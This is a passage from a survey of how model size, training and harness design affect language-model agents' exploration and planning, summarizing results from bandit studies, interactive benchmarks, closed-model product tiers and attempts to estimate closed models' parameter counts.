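The 27B model often chose greedily even after identifying a better arm. When Schmied and colleagues told it to calculate the UCB scores before acting, it correctly identified the best arm in 87% of cases. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the arms it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). They ran this test only at 27B, so it doesn't show whether the gap between identifying the best arm and choosing it changes with size.

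The 27B model did almost as well as UCB when the setup made it try every arm once at the start. It could evidently compare rewards once it had them, but it didn't explore the arms on its own to get them.

Reinforcement learning reduced these problems in the 2B and 9B models but did not remove them. In the 2B model, it raised the share of arms tried by 12 points. It also cut how often the model chose the most frequent action in its history from 70% to 35% when that history contained few repetitions, but the bias remained high when there were many. An extra reward for trying new arms raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%. With twice the limit on reasoning length, the trained 2B model performed as well as the trained 9B model.

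Size can also affect whether a model learns from rewards. In *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning on bandit tasks improved a 7B Qwen2.5 model but not a 3B model, even though the 3B model started at a similar or higher level on the easier tasks. The 3B model did learn when its reward depended on matching the choices of the UCB algorithm.

Training also made the 7B model greedier. After it learned to match UCB, it picked the best arm in 86% of rounds, compared with 63% before training and 81% for UCB itself. However, in 5 of its 64 runs it never chose the best arm again after round 50, compared with 2 of 64 for UCB and none of 64 for the untrained model. With so few runs, the difference from UCB could be chance.

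Models with 32B parameters can still explore badly when the names of the options mislead them. In some tests, *Semantic Bandits* gave the worst of three options an attractive label, such as "Highest," and the best an unattractive one. The study scales regret from 0 (always the best option) to 1 (always the worst). Qwen3-32B scored about 0.16 with meaningless labels, close to the 0.15 of UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, but between 0.71 and 0.90 with misleading rank labels. OLMo-3.1 32B reached 1.00 in one setting, which means it picked the worst option every time. Rewards there had no random variation, so trying each option once would have revealed the best one.

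### Exploring rooms and mazes

Bandits have only a few options, all available from the start. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) instead placed agents in grids of rooms and mazes with hidden rewards and told them to gather information. After each attempt, a program calculated the most reward anyone could collect using only what the agent had discovered. Any gap between that amount and the true maximum must come from poor exploration, regardless of how much the agent itself collected.

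These are the average shares of the rooms that some of the agents visited in the grids:

| Agent | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 79% |
| o1-mini (closed) | 88% |
| Random movement | 69% |

Coverage rose with size in both the Gemma and Mistral families, but most models did worse than random movement. They kept returning to places they had already visited, especially those where they had found high rewards early. Coverage also fell as the grids grew larger. The Mistral models differ in more than size, and the reasoning model o1-mini did best, so parameter count explains only part of the pattern.

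Better exploration doesn't guarantee success either. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents have to find the right tools in a very large collection and combine them correctly. Exploration precision rose from 35% for Qwen3-8B to 62% for Qwen3-32B, but task accuracy rose only from 0% to 2.75%. Task accuracy rose more for Llama models, from 0% at 8B to 19% at 70B, although the 70B model's exploration precision was similar to Qwen3-32B's.

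### Which failures shrink with size

Within a family, larger models usually make fewer execution errors, cope better with long contexts and copy frequent or failed actions less. But they still tend to make further errors after earlier ones, and to settle too soon on the best option found so far. Both tendencies seem to respond more to reasoning, training or a change in the harness than to parameter count. The evidence for settling too soon comes mostly from models of 32B parameters or less, and o1-mini's coverage suggests that this tendency may be weaker in models trained to reason.

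Oddly, larger models copy bad actions less but still tend to repeat bad sums. This may be because a bandit's history shows a low reward next to each bad choice, while the running-sum history doesn't mark wrong totals. Larger models may be better at using feedback but no better at noticing unmarked mistakes. Marking mistakes probably isn't enough to stop models from repeating them, since *Contextual Drag* found that models still followed attempts marked as incorrect. Repeating the running-sum experiment at several model sizes, with the wrong totals marked, would test whether feedback explains the difference.

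## Benchmarks of interactive tasks across open-weight families

Interactive benchmarks are closer to an agent's real work than laboratory tests are, because they involve unfamiliar tools, large databases and goals that the user only partly states. Many include models of several sizes from several open-weight families, so they can show how often the larger model in a family scores higher and how that advantage compares with the differences between families.

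### AgentBench and what has changed since 2023

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 language models in eight settings, including a Linux terminal, a database, a card game, a simulated household and a shopping site. A typical task took between 5 and 50 turns. The best commercial models did far better than the open ones, but it is unclear how much of the gap was due to size. The open models had between 6B and 70B parameters, because the team lacked the computing power to run larger ones, and the commercial developers mostly didn't disclose their models' sizes. The team attributed most failures to weak long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction following, and suggested training on code and on better multi-turn examples, neither of which requires a larger model.

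Open-weight models have since grown well past 70B, but growth in size alone evidently hasn't closed the gap with closed models. The tasks have also become longer. In *AgencyBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 89 turns and 3.4 million tokens on average. It scored 56.5%, while the best open model, GLM-4.6, scored 38.6%. The lowest score, 27.0%, came from a Qwen3 model with 235B total parameters, over three times as many as any open model in the 2023 test.

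### AgentFloor: sixteen open models and GPT-5

Karmakar and Chatterjee designed AgentFloor to remove the distractions of live websites and changing services. All 30 tasks use the same kind of small, fixed database and the same eight tools, which do things like search records, check a constraint or submit a decision. The tasks form six tiers of five, and each tier adds one new demand. An attempt passes only if the agent gives the right answer, uses the required tools in the right order, and does nothing forbidden, such as inventing a tool.

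Gemma 4 26B had the highest overall score of the sixteen open-weight models. These are its results and GPT-5's on matching attempts:

| Tier | New demand | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Follow instructions without tools | 100% | 80.0% |
| A | Make one tool call | 100% | 97.8% |
| B | Use one tool's result in a second call | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| C | Choose the next step based on a result | 53.3% | 51.1% |
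| D | Combine several sources that may conflict | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| E | Carry out a long plan under lasting constraints | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| All | | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The overall difference is 0.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.1 to 5.8). Karmakar and Chatterjee had decided in advance to call two models equivalent if they differed by less than 10 points, so these two count as equivalent overall, although GPT-5 did better on long plans.

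The five Qwen3 models show how the effect of size depends on the task. These are the percentages of attempts they passed:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | All tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 44 | 39 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69 | 40 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76 | 64 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 92 | 84 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96 | 72 | 36 | 9 | 0 | 48.1 |

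Size helps a great deal with a single tool call, but less consistently with two calls or a choice between branches. It makes no visible difference on the two hardest tiers, where every Qwen3 model scores close to zero. The 32B model scored lower than the 14B model on tier B, probably because of how it used its thinking. Switching thinking off raised the 32B model's score on that tier by 12 points, but lowered the 14B model's by 12 and the 8B model's by 9.

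The clearest exception to the trend is Mistral's Ministral 3 family. The 3B model passed 42.7% of its attempts and the 8B model 55.2%, but the 14B model passed only 18.8%. Each model made 750 attempts, so the drop isn't due to chance. It may not reflect worse planning, because the 14B model managed a single tool call only 24% of the time, compared with 88% for the 3B model.

A mismatch between the model and the harness could cause that, since AgentFloor only counts calls made in a model's official tool-calling format. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect a similar mismatch in Mistral Small 24B, which passed 93% of the one-call tasks but 16% of the two-call tasks. But the 14B model also did worse than the 8B model when there were no tools to call (49% against 75%), so the format can't be the whole explanation. Karmakar and Chatterjee say they don't fully understand the result.

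Parameter count is a poor predictor of performance across model families. NVIDIA's 4B Nemotron model passed 49.3% of its attempts, slightly more than Qwen3 32B, and had the best open-weight score on tier D.

### How much the tie with GPT-5 proves

The tie depends partly on the mix of tasks. Two of the six tiers need no more than one tool call, and Gemma passed every attempt on them. On the other four tiers, GPT-5 averaged 46.4% and Gemma 41.7%. With only five tasks per tier, the results for the middle tiers are also very uncertain. On tier D, for example, the interval for the difference runs from 20 points in GPT-5's favor to 16 in Gemma's. The intervals come from resampling prompt wordings and repeated runs of the same tasks, so they don't show how the models would compare on a different set of 30 tasks.

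GPT-5 failed all nine attempts at a task that asks for a summary of an incident and is graded by a program that looks for certain keywords. It failed mainly because it paraphrased the passage in technical terms that the program didn't recognize, so the result is doubtful evidence against the model. GPT-5 had no other failures in the tier without tools.

Karmakar and Chatterjee argue that the check is fair because Gemma always passed it and IBM's 3B Granite model scored 84%. However, 84% is also Granite's score on the whole tier of five tasks. If the figure is that overall score, Granite could have failed up to 20 of its 25 attempts at this task. GPT-5 would have led Gemma by about 3 points overall if its nine summaries had passed, still within the 10-point limit.

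The scores on long plans are too low to support strong conclusions about planning ability. GPT-5 succeeded in five of 49 attempts (10.2%), and Ministral 3 8B did at least as well, with 16%. Some of the failures had simple causes. On one long task, Ministral 3 8B worked out the answer but never submitted it. An explicit instruction to call the submission tool raised its successes from zero in five attempts to five, while four other models given the same instruction stayed at zero. Doubling the step limit raised GPT-5's successes on the same task from one in nine attempts to four.

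The two models also failed in different ways, despite their equal averages. In 63% of its attempts at long plans, GPT-5 gave up early or described a plan without carrying it out. Gemma ran out of steps or invented tools in 77% of its attempts.

GPT-5 is also a 2025 model, and OpenAI has since released several others. AgentFloor shows that a 26B open-weight model can match a leading closed model from the year before on short, well-specified tool tasks, but not that a model of this size matches the best current models or that either model can be trusted with long plans.

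### Reading brain recordings

AgentFloor stops at 32B. Wu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *EEGAgentBench*, cover a much wider range, from 1.7B to 1.6T. They gave 29 models 1,072 problems about electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity in the brain. One of the six problem types is a multiple-choice quiz. In the other five, the agent has to use ten analysis tools, for example to find seizures in a recording of up to four hours or to label every 30 seconds of a night with a sleep stage. The overall score is the average over the six types, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These are some of the open-weight results:

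| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7B | 1.7B | 0.233 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4B | 4B | 0.299 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8B | 8B | 0.332 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 35B | 3B | 0.459 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 122B | 10B | 0.485 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397B | 17B | 0.501 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 0.459 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 0.439 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428B | 23B | 0.530 |
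| Kimi-K2.6 | 1T | 32B | 0.513 |
| LongCat-2 | 1.6T | 48B | 0.445 |

Scores rise with size within both Qwen families, but not consistently across families. MiniMax-M3 beat all four open models with a trillion parameters or more and came second overall, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 35B Qwen3.5 model, with only 3B active parameters, scored higher than both 1.6T models.

The reversal within the DeepSeek-V4 family is weak evidence about planning. Flash leads Pro by 0.020, and about two thirds of that lead comes from the quiz, which involves no tools or planning. Flash answered 29 of the 38 quiz questions correctly and Pro 26. Each model attempted each problem only once, so a difference of three questions could easily be chance.

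The quiz also makes the upward trend look stronger, accounting for over a third of the gain from Qwen3 1.7B to 8B. But the larger Qwen3 models also got better at finding seizures, with scores rising from 0 to 0.047 to 0.143. In the Qwen3.5 family, the seizure score rose from 0.248 to 0.298 to 0.370, while the sleep-stage score rose from 0.161 to 0.208, then fell to 0.185.

The jump from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 may reflect longer context windows as well as size. The small Qwen3 models can take in 32,000 tokens at once and the Qwen3.5 models 256,000, and the tool results from a long recording can fill tens of thousands of tokens.

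### Larger gaps between families than within them

The next set of tests comes from a paper about harness design. Agostino and D'Souza (2026), in *Herding CATs*, apply a rule from radiation safety called ALARA, which stands for "as low as reasonably achievable," to the tools each agent can see. To try out their harness, they ran 22 models from 0.6B to 35B on 115 practical tasks, such as editing files, searching the web and delegating work to another agent. These are the success rates in four of the families:

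| Family | Success rate by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 4%, 1.7B: 28%, 4B: 73%, 8B: 65%, 30B: 81% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: 10%, 2B: 63%, 4B: 58%, 9B: 78%, 35B: 88% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 26%, 12B: 58%, 27B: 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B: 5%, 13B: 32% |

Agostino and D'Souza's results include three cases where a model scored lower than the next smaller model in its family, although they call the trend within families monotonic. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the largest, Qwen3 4B had 84 successes and Qwen3 8B had 75. The six-minute limit on every task may also have lowered the larger models' scores, because the tests ran on consumer hardware, where larger models usually run more slowly.

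The differences between families are much harder to dismiss. Among 4B models, success rates ranged from 26% for Gemma 3 to 73% for Qwen3, and Qwen3 4B beat Gemma 3 27B by 16 percentage points. Agostino and D'Souza attribute these differences to how well each developer trained its models to use tools. That is plausible, but the models also differ in age and in other aspects of their training.

*PlanBench-XL* shows an even wider gap. Its 327 retail tasks each need at least five different tools from a searchable collection of 1,665. The Qwen3 models from 8B to 32B each solved less than 3% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 63.1%, ahead of the closed GPT-5.4 at 51.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13B parameters per token, slightly fewer than Qwen3 14B, but stores about twenty times as many. Its lead over the Qwen3 models could come from the extra stored parameters, newer training or both.

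The weaker models in that test mostly searched forward, for tools that could use the information they already had, and rarely backward, for tools that could produce the information they needed. Qwen3 14B ran about 14 forward searches for every backward one, and Llama 3.1 8B ran nearly 17. Across all ten models, those that searched backward from the goal more often also solved more tasks. This looks like a real difference in planning, but ten models from different families aren't enough to show whether size caused it.

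Household tasks give a more regular picture. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *UniETP*, tested models that read images on 536 tasks in simulated homes, such as washing an object and then heating it. In the easier mode, the agent receives a list of every object in the home and can use combined actions such as "heat with microwave." In the harder mode, it has to search for movable objects and carry out each step separately. Success rates were:

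| Model | Easier mode | Harder mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 41% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59% | 14% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 21% | 8% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 34% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 27% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% | 21% |

The larger model won every comparison within a family, but its lead in points was much smaller in the harder mode. For Gemma 4, the lead fell from 37 points to 11. But the larger Gemma 4 model succeeded a little over twice as often as the smaller one in both modes, so the drop in points alone doesn't show that size stops helping once an agent has to search.

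Training again made up for a large difference in size. After fine-tuning on tasks from the same simulators, Qwen3.5 4B scored 68% in the easier mode, ahead of the untuned Gemma 4 31B at 64% and Qwen3.6 27B at 66%. When Xu and colleagues left one of the four simulators out of the training data, the 4B model still improved on it, so it hadn't just memorized the test environments. Specialized training doesn't always carry over, though. Seven 7B and 8B models built for robotics scored between 11% and 21%, well below the untuned Qwen3.5 4B.

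### Operating software and judging the result

An overall score can hide that size helps much more with one part of a task than another. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates operating image-editing software from judging how strong an edit should be. Each of its 500 tasks has a starting image and a target image made with hidden tool settings. At the first level, the agent receives the tools and the exact settings and only has to apply them. At the second, it receives the target image and the names of the tools, and has to judge how much of each to use.

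To pass, an edit has to cover at least three quarters of the measured color difference between the starting image and the target, and end up close to the target. The agent either writes the settings as a short program or works through the normal interface with mouse and keyboard. These are the pass rates for six of the eight Qwen3.5 sizes, in percent:

| Size | Program, settings given | Program, settings withheld | Interface, settings given | Interface, settings withheld |
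|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 86.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4B | 99.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| 9B | 99.9 | 5.3 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| 27B | 100 | 7.7 | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| 122B (10B active) | 100 | 6.2 | 15.3 | 0.9 |
| 397B (17B active) | 100 | 10.5 | 14.2 | 1.0 |

Judgement seems to improve somewhat with model size, although Yang and colleagues conclude that only operation does. When the agents wrote programs, the pass rate for judging the amount rose from 1.4% to 10.5%, although this took a model almost 500 times as large. The average edit also improved steadily. The smallest model tended to move the image further from the target, while the largest covered 29% of the distance to it on average.

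The interface results are weak evidence about judgement, because the agents could barely operate the interface. The 397B model succeeded 14.2% of the time when it was given the settings. If it judged amounts as well there as it did in programs, it would pass about 10.5% of that 14.2%, or 1.5% of all tasks, compared with the actual 1.0%. Success at operating the interface stopped improving beyond 27B, perhaps because the two larger models have fewer active parameters, but the differences between the three models are within the margin of error.

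The agents' main difficulty was seeing how far the image was from the target. When Yang and colleagues supplied measurements of that difference, the average pass rate of the twelve open models rose from 5.7% to 14.9%, and that of Qwen3.5 27B from 7% to 29%. The two smallest Qwen3.5 models didn't improve significantly. Larger models may therefore be better at turning a known difference into the right settings, even if they can't read it from the images.

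The agents also rarely checked their work. They could render the image up to four times, but the 397B model stopped after the first render in 84% of its attempts with the settings withheld. Further renders help only if the model can recognize what is still wrong. Forcing the open models to use all four rounds raised their average only from 5.6% to 8.2%, while the closed GPT-6.1 Sol went from 19.0% to 50.4%.

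### Investigating without a question

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a database and a subject, such as one hospital patient or one company, and lets it decide what to look into and when to stop. Most other benchmarks tell the agent what to achieve. The agent is scored on how many facts from a prepared list its findings support. The three databases cover hospital records, data from wearable devices and company accounts, with 2,058 listed facts in total.

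A tenfold increase in parameters raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by less than 3%, and in several settings a smaller model beat a larger one. Extending the context window of the 7B and 14B models didn't reliably help either. The newer Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next models, with only 3B to 4B active parameters, ran more rounds of exploration on the hospital and company data. On the wearable data, they ran about as many rounds as the Qwen2.5 models but were more accurate.

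The team concludes that training for agent work matters more than scale. The Qwen2.5 comparison supports this for one older family that had no such training. The comparison between generations is weaker evidence because it measures size only by active parameters, and Qwen3-Next isn't small if all 80B of its parameters are counted.

Much of the difficulty for an agent seems to come from having to set its own goals. Qwen3-Next became more accurate in most settings when the team turned the listed facts into explicit questions. This may be why size had so little effect on Qwen2.5, since a larger model could be better at answering questions about a database without being more likely to generate them itself.

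### Knowing when to stop

Some tasks can't be completed, and the right decision is to stop. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) studies tasks that are impossible, contradictory or missing information that the agent can't recover. It distinguishes between stopping as soon as the problem is clear, stopping only after unnecessary tool calls, and failing to stop before the budget runs out. An airline agent would stop late if it read that a ticket can't be changed and then searched six more dates before telling the customer.

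Larger models may not be better at recognizing when to decline a task, because a model that can think of more things to try also has more ways to keep going. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each task the agent should carry out with a version it should decline. Across 17 models, accuracy was 21 points higher on the tasks to carry out. All 17 solved the same 36% of those tasks, but they all correctly declined the same 9% of the others. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 59.5% and 59.4% on the measure that combines both versions. Although no model passed 60%, larger models could still have an advantage over smaller ones.

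Agents can also stop too early. On seizure detection in *EEGAgentBench*, the five best models typically made 12.5 tool calls per recording and the five worst made three. *PlanBench-XL* prompted agents to keep exploring whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer, but most of them gained less than five points.

### How often the larger model in a family wins

Five of these benchmarks (AgentFloor, *EEGAgentBench*, the ALARA tests, *PlanBench-XL* and the easier mode of *UniETP*) report overall scores for neighboring sizes within one generation of a family. The larger model scored higher in 24 of the 29 comparisons, though in one case by only 0.1 points. The comparisons aren't independent, because 19 of them involve Qwen models and the same models appear in several benchmarks.

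The larger model lost mostly when the size difference was small. It lost four of the 15 comparisons in which it had at most 2.5 times as many parameters as the smaller model, and one of the 14 in which the ratio was higher. In that one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost narrowly to Flash, mostly because of three quiz questions. Of the five losses, only the one in the Ministral family is too large to be chance, and a problem with the harness may explain part of it.

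Within a family, a model several times larger should therefore do better on most tasks with a clear goal and familiar kinds of tools. The advantage is much less certain when the agent has to decide what to investigate or how much to edit, although the evidence for this comes almost entirely from two Qwen generations. On very hard tasks, such as those in AgentFloor's top two tiers, scores are too close to zero to show any trend.

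## Closed models: product tiers, estimated sizes and the gap to open models

Closed models hold most of the top scores on long interactive tasks, but their developers rarely publish parameter counts. To test whether size explains those scores, most studies use product tier or price as a substitute for parameter count, while a recent method estimates size from a model's factual knowledge.

### Price and tier as stand-ins for size

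OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three tiers, from most expensive to cheapest: Sol, Terra and Luna. Anthropic's tiers are Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, assume that the more expensive model in a family is probably larger, which is reasonable because a model with more active parameters costs more to run. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* also connects price with size, describing the model as working at a level that had recently required larger and more expensive ones. But price can at most rank models by size. It doesn't show whether Sol is twice or fifty times as large as Luna.

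Prices also change for reasons unrelated to size. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists both models at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The earlier Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much. The cut could reflect a smaller model, cheaper computing or a lower profit margin. OpenAI charges the same prices for GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show that Astra and Fable 5 are the same size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra next generation work* attributes Astra's ability to finish tasks in fewer tokens to training.

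Tiers from one developer differ in other ways too. The developer may distill a cheap model from an expensive one, put more effort into training its flagship, or set different default amounts of thinking. It may also release the tiers months apart. In OpenAI's comparison table, as reported by the software company Vellum, the older and more expensive Fable 5 scored 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal. The newer and cheaper Opus 5 scored 52.3%, which put the Opus tier ahead until Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

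A product name doesn't always refer to a single model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker fallback model had answered them. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they can recall. A model can't deduce a fact such as the year a small museum opened, so it has to store it. Earlier research suggests that each parameter holds only about two to four bits of factual knowledge, so the number of obscure facts a model recalls should roughly indicate how many parameters it has.

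The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, of which Li discarded 89 as ambiguous or wrong. The hardest ask about things like the research field of a computer scientist whom few people cite. Li gave the questions to 93 open-weight models with known sizes, from 135M to 1.6T, and fitted the line

A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

where A is the average accuracy over the seven levels and N is the parameter count in billions. The slope α is 0.159, so accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measures A and solves for N. The result is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy, since one extra point raises the estimate by 16% and five extra points double it.

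The line fits the open models well, with an R² of 0.91. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. The same line can be used for old and new models because recall at a given size has hardly changed over time.

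For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active ones did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This supports the idea that extra experts mainly store knowledge. It also means that the method can't reveal how many parameters a closed model uses for each token, which may matter more for planning. These are some of the estimates:

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated size | 90% interval |
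|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7T | 1.5T to 15.1T |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5T | 1.1T to 11.2T |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2T | 677B to 6.9T |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.5% | 2.0T | 614B to 6.3T |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 584B | 183B to 1.9T |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236B | 74B to 753B |

The last two rows show the main weakness of the method. Sonnet 5 appears to be more than twice as large as the more expensive Opus 4.8. Li attributes this to Opus refusing to answer more often. A refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so frequent refusals lower the size estimate. Similarly, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. At one of the harder levels, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Judged by accuracy alone, Sonnet 4 would be about 22 times smaller than its predecessor. Li therefore treats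 the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

Other biases can make a model's estimated size too large. Thinking raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 17.3 points, enough to multiply its estimated size by 12. Post-training can also inflate the estimate, as with a 70B model from NVIDIA that was estimated at about 490B. Li had very few open models above a trillion parameters to fit, so the largest estimates are extrapolations.

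The choice of scoring method may matter even more. The first version of the study put GPT-5.5 at 9.7T parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code raised negative scores to zero, which mostly helped small models, and that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5T. They see this as evidence that the method is unreliable and don't claim that 1.5T is right. Li replied with other combinations of settings that gave estimates from 1.9T to 10.4T, and accepted that the method couldn't yet size closed models reliably. The revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers, which removes the disputed step, but its intervals still don't include the uncertainty from choosing a scoring method.

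A second test by Li is more informative about tiers. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got an obscure question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. The median for models from different developers was zero. The two products therefore probably share weights, so Pro customers would be paying for more computation or further training rather than more parameters.

GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4.1 on the symbolic planning tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, although Li's size estimates for the two are almost the same, at 2.0T and 2.2T parameters. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or more, so the models may still differ in size. But the estimates make training to reason a more likely explanation for the improvement than a big increase in size.

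### Mini and standard models in text adventures

The most striking advantage for expensive tiers comes from Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*. They had models play 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, which can take a person more than 30 hours. The agent reads a description of a scene, types a command and sees what happens, for up to 500 steps. It has no outside tools, but it keeps the full history of the game in its context and can return to any earlier point. The score is the average share of essential checkpoints reached, first without help and then with the games' official hint booklets:

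| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.4% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 57.2% |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% |

Phan and colleagues conclude that scale is important for exploratory tasks. The cheaper model did worse in every pair, but size is only one possible reason. The two Grok models come from different generations. The reasoning models all had a high thinking budget but may have written different amounts, and models that wrote more usually got further, up to a point.

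The hints raised Gemini Pro's lead over Flash from 9 points to 29, but Opus's lead over Sonnet only from 9 to 11. Flash may have had particular trouble applying a long booklet of cryptic clues to its current position. Applying clues is a useful planning skill, but it differs from exploring without help.

Gaps between tiers can be much smaller on other tasks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Mistral AI release new hardware-efficient language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini came within 5% of GPT-5.4 on one programming test and one computer-use test. Small models may have improved since 2025, or developers may train them more heavily for these tasks than for adventure games.

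### Computer use in OSWorld-Pro

Wang and colleagues compared tiers on 305 tasks in a Linux desktop environment. A task has 9.2 subgoals on average, and each one depends on those before it. The agent succeeds if it completes every feasible subgoal. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the judge and agreed with human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals. It ranked its own attempts below those of four Claude models, so it doesn't seem to have favored itself. With every model at its highest level of thinking, the results were:

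| Model | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 67.1 | $5.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 108.7 | $2.47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 76.0 | $3.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 53.3 | $9.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 60.2 | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.8% | 54.9 | $4.98 |

Wang and colleagues find no obvious evidence that larger size alone improves performance. Sonnet 5 beat Opus 5 by two of the 305 tasks and Luna beat Terra by eleven, but these gaps are too small to show that the cheaper models are better. With 305 tasks, two models scoring near 75% would have to differ by about seven points before chance became an unlikely explanation, although comparing them task by task might detect a smaller difference. Any advantage for the expensive tier must also be small here. Sol could be up to about seven points better than Luna, but it is very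 unlikely to be 29 points better, which was the gap between the two Gemini models with hints.

The cheaper models may have made up for a weakness by taking more steps. Sonnet 5 took 43% more than Opus 5. Its overall score also averages over differences between tasks. It scored 11 points higher than Opus 5 on tasks that involve at least four applications, but 14 points lower on unfamiliar versions of Linux. Both differences are near the limit of what chance could produce.

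The amount of thinking can also change the order of the tiers. Wang and colleagues tested the three GPT-5.6 models as judges of other agents' work, comparing their step-by-step verdicts with people's. At maximum effort, Luna scored 75.7, Terra 80.9 and Sol 82.0, so the order followed price. But Luna at maximum effort beat Sol with no thinking (74.8), and Terra at maximum effort beat Sol at medium effort (80.1). A comparison of tiers at their default settings could therefore reflect differences in default effort rather than in the models.

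### Developers' results for the tiers on sale

The tiers don't rank consistently in developers' own figures either. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 on coding tasks in a terminal, with Sol at 88.8% and Luna again slightly ahead of Terra, at 84.3% to 82.5%. A mode of Sol that uses several agents at once scored 91.9%.

In Anthropic's results, the gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 depends on the task. Opus scored 69.2% and Sonnet 63.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to the pricier Opus*. On a test of knowledge work, Sonnet scored 1,618 points and Opus 1,615.

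Some of the largest gains came between versions of the same tier. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where an agent plans and carries out a scientific investigation, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, in Anthropic figures reproduced by Vellum. Opus 5's score of 29.0% isn't clearly different from Fable 5's, given standard errors of about four points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. A change in size or better training could have contributed to either gain.

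The harness can affect a benchmark score almost as much as the product tier does. Claude Mythos 5 scores 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in OpenAI's comparison and 88.0% in Anthropic's own harness. This 3.7-point difference is nearly as large as the one between Sol and Luna.

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) avoids this problem by running every model in one harness. These are some of its results from October:

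| Model | Score | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.64% | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.27% | $1.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83.15% | $0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.15% | $0.63 |

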